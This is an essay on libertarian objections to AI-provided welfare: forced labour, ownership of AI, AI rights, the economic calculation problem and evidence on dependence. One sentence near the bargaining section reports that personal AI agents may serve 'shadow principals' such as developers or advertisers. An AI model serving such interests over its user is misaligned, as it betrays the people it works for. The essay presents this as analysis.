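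Vallentyne also argues that forced labour might sometimes be just. Suppose you owe me money, have no savings and refuse to repay me. If the only way to get the money back is to make you work and hand over some of your wages, doing so may be permissible. Comparing a tax to forced labour therefore doesn't tell us whether people have an enforceable duty to pay it, which is what matters. Nozick could say they have no such duty because their wages are fully theirs. But ownership is a bundle of rights, and a person might have every right over her wages except immunity from certain taxes. Vallentyne thinks Nozick assumed full ownership and did little to show that anyone has it.

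Moore (2021) is among those who still defend the comparison, in *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft*. Nozick himself moved away from it. Richard Salsman writes in the *Independent Review* that Nozick amended his view of taxation and later endorsed inheritance taxes. An heir usually hasn't worked for what she inherits, so a tax on it takes none of her labor. The same would be true of someone who inherited a very productive machine.

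### A clinic with half a member of staff

In an invented example, a town has 1,000 residents, 500 of whom have jobs. Its clinic employs ten people full time. Each works 1,800 hours a year for 50,000, funded by a local tax that all workers pay equally. All workers earn the same hourly wage. Then an AI with robots takes over nearly all the clinic's work, so the clinic needs only one half-time worker and 75,000 a year for power and chips.

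| | Ten staff | AI and half a post |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of human work in the clinic per year | 18,000 | 900 |
| Yearly cost to the town | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly tax per worker | 1,000 | 200 |
| Hours each worker works per year to pay it | 36 | about 7 |

(The figures assume that the staff who leave find other work at the same wage.)

The hours that somebody has to work in the clinic, which are Bornschein's concern, fall by 95 per cent. The hours that people work to pay for the clinic, which are Nozick's concern, fall by only 80 per cent, because power and chips cost money even if nobody in the town makes them. Both are part of the residual human cost. An AI could therefore eliminate nearly all the compulsory nursing and still leave people paying a noticeable tax.

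Most of Bornschein's argument survives the change. Someone still has a duty to make sure that people get what they have a right to, but the duty now consists mostly of keeping a machine running. What fails is the claim that medical care requires many human doctors and nurses, and without it nobody can infer that people have a duty to enter those professions. The quarrel with Stanczyk and Berkey goes away too. If machines can supply food and medicine, society can provide them, leave everyone free to choose a job, and force nobody. (The same goes for the police, so machines could perhaps run a minimal state with very few recruits.)

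Bornschein also says that his argument doesn't rule out a right to rescue when providing it places little burden on others. In this town, that exception would cover a great deal. He distinguishes a right to rescue from a welfare right by the size of the burden, so the two barely differ once the burden is small enough. Someone who agrees with his whole argument could therefore accept an enforceable right to the AI's care.

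Nye (2020) argues in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards* that light coercion is acceptable when it prevents enormous harm and places only a trivial burden on the person coerced, a principle that would support such a right. In one of his cases, a selfish man called Joe won't wade into a pond to save a drowning child because he doesn't want wet feet. You are too far away to help, but he has left his $200 shoes beside you, and you can threaten to ruin them unless he goes in. Nye thinks the threat is clearly permissible. A tax of $200 a year that keeps a town alive looks similar, although Joe has to get his feet wet only once and the tax comes every year. A strict libertarian would deny that you may touch Joe's shoes.

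Anyone the town conscripted to fill the half post would have the same complaint as each of the ten conscripts before her. The forced-labour objection has weakened only in that the town is now much less likely to need a conscript. Suppose each of the 500 workers independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to work in the clinic at the going wage. The chance of finding at least ten willing people is then about 3 per cent, whereas the chance of finding at least one is over 99 per cent.

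In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suggest that even if machines did almost all work, everyone might still be required to do a share of caring for others. They think robots will be able to feed, wash and lift people, but not to love a child or sympathise with a lonely old man, because robots lack the emotions involved. They expect women to go on doing most of this emotional care while men enjoy their leisure, and they cite evidence that stay-at-home fathers do 19 hours of childcare a week while their working partners do 21. Requiring everyone to do a share is meant to make the division fair. They admit that this would involve some coercion, but say that it would only override an unreasonable wish to live off other people's work.

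So even with nearly all work automated, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns propose the forced labour that Bornschein warned about. Their proposal also seems to undermine itself. They consider a robot's care inadequate because it isn't sincere, but the state can't make a conscript sincerely care about the dying stranger he is ordered to sit with, and she may be able to tell if he doesn't. They concede that some conscripts might be bad at caring or not interested in it, and think this needs more thought.

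### What machines can do now

A clinic with half a member of staff is still a long way off, though progress has been fast in work that people do on computers. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the test, reported a score of 2.5 per cent for the best agent. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about sixteen times as high. The work still falls short in more than half the projects, so a client can't yet do without people.

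Robots are harder to judge. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picking and packing car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines succeeds 96 per cent of the time. A robot that fails one time in 25 may be good enough to pack car parts, but not to lift a frail patient out of bed. General-purpose language models can also control robots, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks with a simulated humanoid.

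Medicine combines both kinds of work. The AI that prescribes on its own in Utah treats only acne. An AI could probably do much of the town clinic's paperwork today, and perhaps some routine consultations, but people would still have to do most of the nursing. The worldwide shortage of nurses and midwives is much larger than that of doctors, so Bornschein's argument still applies to hands-on work almost as it did when he wrote it.

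### Four ways to get the machine

However little work the clinic needs, somebody owns the AI. Suppose first that its owner, Ruth, gives it to the town, along with a fund to pay for its power and its one half-time employee. Libertarians would have no reason to object. Nozick even complains that other theories of justice cover only who should receive things and leave out people's right to give them away. But Ruth's gift doesn't show that the sick had a right to the AI beforehand, and if she only lends it, she can ask for it back.

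The town might instead have bought the AI years ago with tax money. A resident who thinks taxation is theft will say the town bought it with stolen money. But switching the machine off wouldn't return anything to anyone, and free treatment might count as a partial refund. Nye makes a similar argument about workers who have lost out to automation. Governments paid for much AI research, partly out of taxes on people with low wages. Libertarians who call those taxes theft should therefore agree that these workers deserve restitution when the technology threatens their living standards.

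The restitution argument is ingenious, but what each person is owed depends on what they lost. The richest taxpayer in the town would have the largest claim, and a sick newborn, who has never paid tax, would have none unless she inherited one. The argument therefore supports a dividend for past taxpayers better than a clinic that treats people according to need.

A third possibility is that Ruth keeps the AI and the town taxes her profits to pay for the clinic. Vallentyne points out that Nozick's comparison with forced labour covers only income from labour, not interest, rents or profits. If the AI earns money while Ruth is asleep, taxing that money takes none of her time. Nozick would still object, because he counts seizing profits as a way of appropriating what other people do. That reply is reasonable if the profits are Ruth's reward for years spent building the AI. It is much weaker if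 her uncle left her the AI, and she can then object only that she owns it.

Even a small tax may be enough to raise the property objection. On Vallentyne's definition, full ownership of a thing rules out any tax on merely having or using it, so a tax of 200 infringes this right just as a tax of 1,000 does. The objection therefore still applies as the clinic needs fewer people, and it could become more important. If machines do most of the work, wages will make up less of the economy, and a government that wants to tax anything will have to tax the owners.

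Finally, the town could seize the machine. Nobody has to do extra work, so the forced-labour objection hardly applies, but Ruth loses everything she had in it. According to Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, Nozick thought rights were nearly absolute but left open whether people may infringe them to avoid a "catastrophic moral horror". Nye borrows a milder case from the philosopher Peter Unger, in which a woman will drown in a hurricane unless you take a billionaire's yacht without his permission. Most people would take it, even though saving her would do a million dollars' worth of damage to the yacht.

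Most people would also give Ruth's AI back after the epidemic. The case supports commandeering it during an epidemic, and perhaps compensating her for its use, but not keeping it for the ordinary illnesses that every town has each year. Someone who cares mainly about consequences has a further reason to hesitate, since people may not build such machines if they expect towns to take them.

### Whether the owner's title is complete

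All this assumes that Ruth fully owns the AI. People make machines out of materials that originally belonged to nobody in particular, and John Locke held that a person may take such materials only if "enough and as good" is left for others. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) accepts a weak limit on acquiring property, which is that taking something must not leave other people worse off because they can no longer use it. The owner of the only water hole in a desert therefore can't charge whatever he likes, even if the other holes dried up through no fault of his own. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because the sick are no worse off than if he had never made it and anyone else can still get the chemicals.

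Ruth will say that she is like the researcher. On Nozick's theory she is mostly right, so she may let a patient die whom her machine could cure for almost nothing. This holds even if the town's human doctors have gone out of business, because Nozick doesn't count competition as making people worse off in the relevant sense. Ruth's position is weaker if her AI uses so much land, power and metal that other people can't get enough, because the researcher used only chemicals that were easy to find. Nozick also suggests that patents should last about as long as it would have taken someone else to invent the same thing. If several companies were close to building an AI like Ruth's, she couldn't stop them from copying hers for long.

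Nye defends a stronger proviso with a story about a shipwreck. Bill reaches a desert island first, fences it off, and lets the other survivors come ashore only if they become his slaves. Nye concludes that people whose property traces back to an acquisition that left others too little must help those others escape destitution when they can do so fairly easily. Ruth can help very easily because her machine does the work, and under Nye's proviso her refusal becomes harder to justify as the AI improves.

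A follower of Nozick would say that Nye's rule is no longer the same kind of rule. Nozick forbids making people worse off, whereas Nye requires that they end up with enough, which comes close to assuming the welfare right that libertarians deny. That criticism seems fair. But Nozick himself says that his rule would apply only in a catastrophe or a situation like a desert island, and people who aren't already libertarians may wonder why it should demand so little.

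Left-libertarians reach a different result by basing the tax only on raw materials. Vallentyne describes a rule under which people can own unowned resources they claim only if they pay a tax equal to the competitive market value of the rights over them. The money goes towards equality of opportunity. Suppose the rights over the land, water and minerals used for Ruth's AI would fetch 30,000 a year. She owes that amount whether she makes a profit or a loss, and keeps whatever her own skill added. In the invented town, this would cover less than a third of the clinic's costs. Bornschein allows for such payments but thinks they should probably be made in money rather than food or medicine. A share of the money could easily be too little for someone with an expensive illness.

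The philosopher Karl Widerquist directs the charge of forced labour at property owners. Widerquist (2013), in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, tells of a student who plans to settle on free land in Nevada. On his way home he passes a casino in empty country, which he can ignore if he doesn't like it. Twenty years later casino owners hold the whole state, and he can't eat or sleep without working for one of them or for somebody who already has. Every owner tells him truthfully that he is free to go somewhere else, but Widerquist thinks the system as a whole forces him to serve, and that most poor people today are in the same position. Widerquist sees real freedom as the power to say no. Widerquist (2006), in *Property and the Power to Say No*, argues for securing that power with an unconditional basic income, paid by those who own property to those who don't.

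Nozick would deny that the casinos force anyone to do anything. On his account, a man with few options is forced to act only if other people limited those options by threatening force that they had no right to use. But the casino owners do threaten force against anybody who sleeps on their land or takes their food. Whether the student is a forced labourer therefore depends on whether the owners are entitled to keep him out, which is what is in dispute. Taxpayers who say that the state forces them to work have a similar problem, since they assume that the money was fully theirs.

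AI makes the student's position worse. The casinos in the story need staff, so he can at least sell his labour. If machines dealt the cards and swept the floors, no owner would have any reason to hire him. Nobody would be forcing him to serve anyone, and he would still have nothing to eat. The part of Widerquist's argument that concerns forced service would no longer apply, but the complaint that other people have taken all the land would remain, and it would be more urgent. (Whether people who get an income for nothing stop making an effort is a separate worry, and partly an empirical one.)

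### If the machine has rights

The discussion so far has treated the AI as property, but it might have moral standing of its own. Vallentyne summarizes Nozick's test for having rights as a kind of autonomous agency, which involves being rational, having free will, and being able to follow moral principles and guide one's life by an overall plan. Species isn't part of the test, so an AI that passed it would have rights, and on libertarian premises it would presumably own itself.

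In that case, Ruth couldn't give the AI away, and the town couldn't buy or seize it. Making it run the clinic day and night would be forced labour, so the work it had taken over from nine and a half people would again be open to the objection. The town could pay it a wage, but if the town then taxed that wage to help others, Nozick's original objection would apply, with the AI as the taxpayer.

The AI president in Scott Alexander's essay has no wants of its own. A machine like that probably has no plan for its life and would fail Nozick's test. Vallentyne discusses another view, that rights protect a being's interests as well as its choices. On that view the machine might still have rights, but only if things could go well or badly for it.

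An AI that did have wants might love medicine and volunteer, which would remove the objection if its consent was valid. But somebody would have trained it to love medicine, possibly to get that consent. Parents also shape what their children want, though much less precisely. Libertarians rely on consent to distinguish a gift from a theft, so they would need to explain when a being designed by people can give it. If the AI's consent were valid, the AI could also withdraw it and resign, and a town that had dismissed its doctors would then face the shortage that Bornschein imagined.

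## The objection that no central planner knows enough

Even if the town gets its machine for free and nobody has to work for it, the machine still has to decide what to make, how to make it and who should have it. Many free-market economists think no planner can do this well for a whole society, however kind or clever. Unlike the complaint about forced labour, this objection is about what is possible, so a capable enough machine might prove it wrong.

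### What prices do

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the argument when many socialists hoped to abolish markets in land, machinery and raw materials. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), he asks how a society without such markets would decide whether to build a railway. The railway would use iron, coal and labour but make goods cheaper to move. Market prices let people compare its costs with its savings. Without prices, a planner has tonnes of material and hours of labour but no common unit for comparing them, and can't tell whether the iron would be more useful as ploughs.

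Mises grants that a central planner may know exactly which goods people need most, and that it can see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. He thinks it still couldn't find the cheapest way to produce those goods, because a modern economy has countless half-finished goods with countless possible uses. In his view, comparing those uses requires prices, which can arise only when separate owners trade the half-finished goods.

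Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, focused more on who knows what. One of his examples is a shipper who earns his living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper's knowledge is local and may be out of date within a week. Prices let people act on such knowledge without sharing it. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and thousands of firms use less, though hardly any of them need to know why it rose.

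Mises and Hayek were objecting to a planner that replaces the market, so their arguments are a weak objection to a free AI clinic that operates within one. Mises had a low opinion of enterprises run by cities and states, but he accepted that they can calculate, because a socialist enterprise in a market economy can use market prices and copy improvements from private firms. An AI clinic can likewise look up what power and chips cost.

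### Lange's computer

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could imitate a market by trial and error. They would raise the price of a good when people wanted more of it than there was, and lower the price when unsold goods piled up. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange wrote that answering the objection had become much simpler, since a computer could solve the equations for balancing supply and demand in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device of the pre-electronic age.

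Lange admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and he wanted to keep markets for consumer goods, partly to check the computer's forecasts. A future AI could do far more than the computers Lange had in mind. But a planner has at least four problems: computing the best plan from known facts, collecting those facts, learning what people want when they are unsure or have a reason to lie, and discovering goods that nobody has thought of yet.

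A hypothetical hospital has 100 free beds tonight, and 140 people want one. Sixty of them need it urgently, and a bed is worth 9 points to each. The other 80 would only be more comfortable, so a bed is worth 3 points to each of them.

### Computing the answer

If the AI knows all this, the problem is trivial. It admits the 60 urgent patients and any 40 of the others, for a total of 660 points.

Planning a national economy is much harder, but perhaps not hopeless. *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) cites Paul Cockshott's projection that a supercomputer could draw up a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. So far researchers have calculated such plans only for small test economies, so the projection depends heavily on how computing time grows with the number of products. With a standard method, it grows roughly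 with the cube of that number, so a plan for 200 million products would take about 8 million times as long as a plan for one million. Cockshott suggests that his own algorithm scales much better, and by his formula the larger plan would take only about 280 times as long.

The calculation also yields something like Mises's missing prices. The shadow price of a resource is how much the best possible plan would improve if the planner had one more unit. In the hospital, a 101st bed would go to somebody with a mild complaint, so the shadow price of a bed is 3 points. If there were only 50 beds, it would be 9. A manager deciding whether to turn a storeroom into a ward could use this number much as she would a market price, although nobody has traded any beds.

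Dapprich and Greenwood admit that their kind of plan sets totals for whole sectors, and that planning for each firm would take far more computing. Still, the lack of computing power looks like the version of the problem that a very capable AI is most likely to overcome. Hayek didn't rest his case on it. He thought that a planner who had all the relevant information would face only a problem of logic.

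### Collecting the data

The shadow price was right only because the example supplied the points. Hayek argued that a central authority would have to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. That fairly described a ministry with paper forms. An AI that could track every cargo and talk to every shopkeeper at once wouldn't need to lump anything together, and it would know about the shipper's half-empty ships.

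Hayek's followers reply that some of the data don't exist until people trade. Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that the relevant knowledge emerges only through the exchange of property rights, so more computing power can't replace it. Lambert and Fegley (2023), in *Economic Calculation in Light of Advances in Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, draw on Mises to argue similarly that without private property and exchange in the means of production, there are no suitable numbers to calculate with. AIER, an American free-market institute, adds that machines could copy the market's results only once, because nobody would be trading after that and the machines would have nothing to update their figures with.

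This is a serious problem for an AI that learns only from old market records. It is less serious for one that keeps producing new data. In Dapprich's scheme, people buy consumer goods with tokens, and the planner adjusts each token price until supply matches demand. If apples then sell for more than their shadow cost, the plan grows more apples. Boettke and Candela could say that nobody in this scheme risks their own wealth on a guess about what iron will be worth next year, so nobody has a strong reason to guess well. Dapprich and Greenwood leave the question of incentives open. With human managers it is a hard one, but an AI manager with no wants of its own might work just as carefully without a profit. (The people it gets its information from would still have wants.)

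### Getting honest answers

Now suppose that all 140 people tell the hospital that their need is urgent. If the AI treats every claim as true and draws lots, about 17 of the 60 patients whose need really is urgent go without a bed, and the expected total falls from 660 points to 557.

An AI doctor could examine everyone, which would expose most of the exaggeration. It would have more trouble finding out how frightened a patient is, or how much she would rather sleep at home. An economist might suggest an auction. Each resident gets the same number of tokens, the 100 highest bidders get beds, and each of them pays the highest losing bid. Everyone then does best by bidding what a bed is worth to them. Suppose the highest losing bid is 12 tokens. Someone who values a bed at 30 gains nothing by bidding 50, because she pays 12 either way. Someone who values it at 8 and bids 50 pays 12 for something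 worth 8 to him.

But bidding with tokens works only if people can spend their leftover tokens on other things they want. Otherwise everybody would bid everything they had. Tokens that buy many different things are more or less money, so the AI would have rebuilt a market to find out what people want. It would also have to give extra tokens to people who are often ill, and it would still have to judge their need to decide how many.

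People may also struggle to say what they want even when they are trying to be honest. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared writing a prompt with making choices as ways to convey preferences to an AI. As few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as the prompt did, and participants often picked the less accurate method. An AI should therefore observe what people choose and not rely on what they tell it. That is encouraging for AI, but people need real alternatives to choose between, and a planner that had abolished them would have much less to observe.

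### Discovering new goods

Some preferences don't exist yet. Lange himself noted that the television industry created the demand for television sets. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and Machines*, follow Hayek in calling competition a discovery procedure, in which entrepreneurs test ideas and lose money when they are wrong. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that a planned economy eliminates these entrepreneurs and that no AI could replace them. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* similarly argues that AI models compress patterns from existing markets and can't generate the forward-looking knowledge that entrepreneurs produce.

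The objection that no central planner knows enough probably doesn't apply to every possible AI. An AI could invent a new kind of hospital bed, offer it to a thousand patients and drop it if nobody liked it. The economist Robert Murphy objects that a planner would have to consider infinitely many potential products, including holidays on Mars. Dapprich and Greenwood relay the sensible reply that entrepreneurs, too, consider only a finite number.

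A better reason to worry is that a single planner would try fewer ideas. Entrepreneurs have different hunches, and one of them can spend her own money on an idea that the rest think is silly. If a single AI does all the planning and finds the idea silly, nobody tries it. The AI could set up rival copies of itself, but they might share its blind spots. A simpler solution would be to leave people free to start their own projects. An AI with an enforced monopoly would therefore still face Hayek's problem of discovery, but one that competed with everybody else would mostly escape it.

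### Sharing rules designed by AI

Researchers have tested AI planners on people, though only in small games. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had groups of four people play ten rounds. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three each received the same amount, between two and ten. Players could put coins into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent and was then paid out according to a rule.

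If the rule splits the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin she puts in, so everyone is tempted to let the others pay. Under the "libertarian" rule, each player gets back 1.6 coins for every coin she puts in, which removes the temptation but keeps the rich player ahead. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players according to the share of their own coins that they contribute, so a player who puts in two coins out of two gets as much as one who puts in ten out of ten.

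The researchers trained neural networks to play and vote like people, and then trained an AI to design a rule that would win the networks' votes. New groups of real players, 2,508 people in all, tried the AI's rule and one of the other rules, then voted on which to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. It had no clear lead over the liberal egalitarian rule when the starting coins were most unequal. The AI's rule also rewarded people for the share they gave, but returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. In a separate test it won 63.3 per cent of the votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote.

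Another result seems to support Hayek's objection. A second AI was trained on simulated players who were perfectly self-interested, instead of on imitations of real people. When players started with unequal numbers of coins, its rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone was worse off, including the poor. The AI was good at optimising, but it failed because it lacked knowledge of how people actually behave.

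*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which the common pool could run dry. A planner handed out resources to four players, who kept what they liked and returned the rest. Whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent. The first experiment had 640 people in 160 groups, and each game lasted up to 40 rounds. Under equal shares, only 5 per cent of games ended with all four players still active. When the planner gave people resources in proportion to what they had last returned, 60 per cent of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players still active. When the AI was the planner, people took home about 150 per cent more than under the proportional rule, with less inequality, and all four players were still active at the end of a little over a third of the games. The AI often cut players off,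 but usually only for a short time. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the AI and was easier to explain, and players preferred it to the AI.

These are impressive results for an AI planner, and the simulated players in the later study behaved almost exactly like real ones. But everybody in these games wants coins, the planner sees every move, and the researchers chose its goal, so the games leave out most of what makes the hospital case difficult. The 2022 rule also helped the poorer players at the rich player's expense, and a majority vote doesn't show that the rich player agreed to it.

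### Bargaining through AI agents

AI could also help people do without a planner. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, agrees with Hayek that planners can't know enough. He wants everyone to have an AI agent that knows their wishes and bargains on their behalf. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people could settle conflicts over things like pollution by private deals if bargaining were cheap. At present, finding everyone bothered by a lorry's fumes would cost more than the deal was worth.

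With AI agents, bargaining might cost almost nothing. In Krier's example, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child asks a high price for letting a diesel lorry into the street. The lorry's agent pays or picks another route. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, all the agents drop their prices to clear the road for her. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, similarly imagines agents that represent us faithfully and negotiate cheaply for us.

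This is a neat answer to the problem of collecting data, because nobody has to bring the data together, but people could still overstate what they want. Suppose a developer needs the consent of every homeowner in a street. Krier proposes that each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and that software turns these into one joint offer at a common price. He thinks owners would then do best by being honest, since overstating their minimum wouldn't increase their own payment. That seems wrong if everyone has to agree, because the owner with the highest minimum sets the price. If three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30, the common price has to be 30, and the third owner can raise it to 40 by claiming a minimum of 40, as long as the developer can afford it.

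His other safeguard, which would probably work better, is a recurring tax on whatever value an owner claims. At 2 per cent, pretending your house is worth 10 million would cost you 200,000 a year. Unfortunately, somebody who really did value the house that much would pay the same tax.

Krier acknowledges other limits. Somebody has to decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, because that determines who pays whom. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute his land because he needs cash, not because he minds the pollution less. Courts would still have to enforce the deals. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, add that a personal agent may also serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or an advertiser.

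One reader of Krier's essay pointed out that some friction is useful. AI has made it trivial to send tailored CVs in bulk, so an application now shows less about how much someone wants the job. Similarly, if everyone's agent can plead eloquently for a bed at the hospital, pleading might no longer help the hospital find the people who need one.

### What abundance changes

Hayek was worried about waste, which matters less when there is plenty of everything. If robots can add 40 beds for next to nothing, the hospital can admit all 140 people, and nobody has a reason to lie to get a bed. An AI kitchen that can't tell who wants fish and who wants lentils can cook both for everyone and compost the leftovers. So many people can't afford a healthy diet now that a planner could waste a third of a huge harvest and still be a great improvement.

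Basic needs are also fairly predictable. People will need about as much food next year as they did this year. Mises granted that an unchanging society could do without economic calculation, and Hayek wrote that economic problems arise only because of change. So the objection is weak against an AI that supplies staples, at least until an epidemic or a failed harvest upsets the plan. Wasted meals would still use land and power that other people might want.

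Some things would stay scarce however many robots there were, such as houses overlooking a bay. Krier imagines a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a private party, and whose agent must make an offer to everyone who would lose access. A planner would instead have to judge how much an afternoon on the beach matters to each of them. Status is scarce by definition, since an AI can't let every runner win a race. Attention is scarce too. A singer with a million admirers would need nearly six years to give each of them one minute, working eight hours a day without a day off.

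Other people's time may be the hardest of these to share out. A patient in one of the 100 beds might want nothing from the AI except a visit from her daughter. Even if the AI knows exactly how much the mother wants the visit and how little the daughter wants to come, it can't please them both, and ordering the daughter to go would be conscription.

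## Dependence, effort and the value of hardship

Even if the AI solved its planning problems and everyone in the town had free food, free medicine and a comfortable house, some critics would expect this to end badly for the residents. The most familiar complaint is Caplan's, that benefits discourage work. Others fear that people who rely on help forget how to manage without it, or that a life without hardship is worse even for someone who stays capable.

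These claims often appear together, but each could be true without the others. A surgeon who retires at 50 has stopped working but could still take out an appendix. A taxi driver who follows satellite directions all day works as hard as ever, but he may no longer be able to find his way without them. Researchers therefore can't tell whether people are losing their skills by counting the hours they work. Nor can they establish that an easy life is a bad one by measuring hours or skills, because that depends on what makes a life good.

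### Whether people stop working

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in Texas and Illinois that gives unusually detailed evidence on what people do with free money. In the trial, run by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 at the start. Their average household income was about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised it by 40 per cent.

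In the January 2026 version of the results, recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and the share of them in the labour market was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. The researchers call the effect moderate, and it grew over the three years. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers ruled out even small increases in childcare, exercise or self-improvement. The money made people happier for a year, after which they were about as happy as the control group.

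So the claim about work is probably true, although smaller payments often show no such effect. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) count at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025 in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four of the 30 paid at least 500 people, so many individual results are noisy. Most payments were also modest. Vivalt and colleagues mention a scheme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for less than a year, and another that pays new mothers $333 a month for six years. Neither had a detectable effect on employment.

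Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In a 2022 study, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect on overall employment, though part-time work became more common. This evidence is useful because, unlike a short trial, the dividend is permanent and goes to almost everyone. But the dividend is small. In 2019 it was $1,606, less than a seventh of what each OpenResearch recipient got in a year.

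This is weak evidence about an AI that provides everything. A family can't live on $1,000 a month, so the recipients still needed jobs. They also knew the money would stop after three years, so abandoning a career for it would have been rash. Most of their neighbours kept working, which may have made idleness embarrassing.

If household earnings kept falling by 28 cents for each dollar received, the average household in the trial would stop earning altogether once it received about $107,000 a year. The million-dollar dividend in *AI 2040* is far larger. Such a linear extrapolation is unreliable, and plenty of rich people work, but the trials give no good reason to expect that most people would keep working if they received that much.

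It may not matter much if people choose not to work. A welfare state needs workers because their taxes support everyone else, but a town whose machines grow its food loses little when a resident quits his job to go fishing. Anyone who still objects must think that quitting is bad for the resident himself.

### Whether help makes people less capable

One danger is that he forgets how to do things. Researchers have tested this mostly in education, because it is easy to give students help and then set them an exam without it.

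In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to solve fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that had the answers, but they lost it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, they solved 57 per cent of those three problems, while people who had worked alone solved 74 per cent. That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded anyone who did badly on the earlier problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but not those helped by the AI. A second experiment screened everyone beforehand instead. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap was smaller, at 71 per cent against 77 per cent.

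People who said they had mainly asked for answers, about 61 per cent of the AI group, did worst. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison isn't randomised, but the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. The effect is worrying for a session of about 15 minutes. But nobody's pay depended on the answers, so some people may have done worse simply because they were annoyed to lose the assistant.

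A larger trial at the University of Maryland, led by a different Liu, Jing Liu, lasted a semester. According to Playtech's *AI la facultate*, it covered 30 instructors and 2,379 students and randomly selected which instructors' classes got an AI study assistant. Among the 1,353 students taking the same courses, final grades were 4.12 points out of 100 lower in the classes with the assistant. Across the whole sample, the gap was 2.88 points and not statistically significant.

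Use of the assistant probably doesn't explain the entire 4.12-point gap, because only about 15 per cent of students with access ever opened it. Each of them would have had to lose around 28 points, which is hard to believe. According to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, thinks the offer may have led students to believe that AI was acceptable in general and to use other chatbots. The students who used the assistant mostly wanted answers, explanations or solutions. Fewer than one in a hundred of their requests were for feedback on their own work.

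Other trials found that AI help improved learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that university teachers designed for their own classes, with 7,200 students in all. Classes were randomly assigned to start using the tools at once or a term later. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile, though the true gain could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59. Most of the teachers made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer.

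That suggests an AI should make people try first, but in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did better than those who first had to read on their own. The tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations in the study of 334 students. In Chile, *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) found that urging students to use an AI assistant did not improve their results, while teaching them how to use it raised exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. *StudentBench*, a 2026 comparison of AI and human tutors, found that the two produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school.

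So help from an AI doesn't have to make people less capable, and a well-designed AI can teach about as well as a person. But many people would rather be given the answer than be coached. The Tennessee schools in *One Click Away* gave pupils an AI tutor that coached them without giving them the answers, and the pupils rarely used it. Over a school year their maths scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, about as much as with the same exercises without AI.

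These students were learning something new. The town's residents would more often lose skills they already had, and the evidence on that is thinner. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced Polish doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI after their clinics had introduced it. But the study compared results before and after the introduction, so something else that changed in the meantime may explain the drop.

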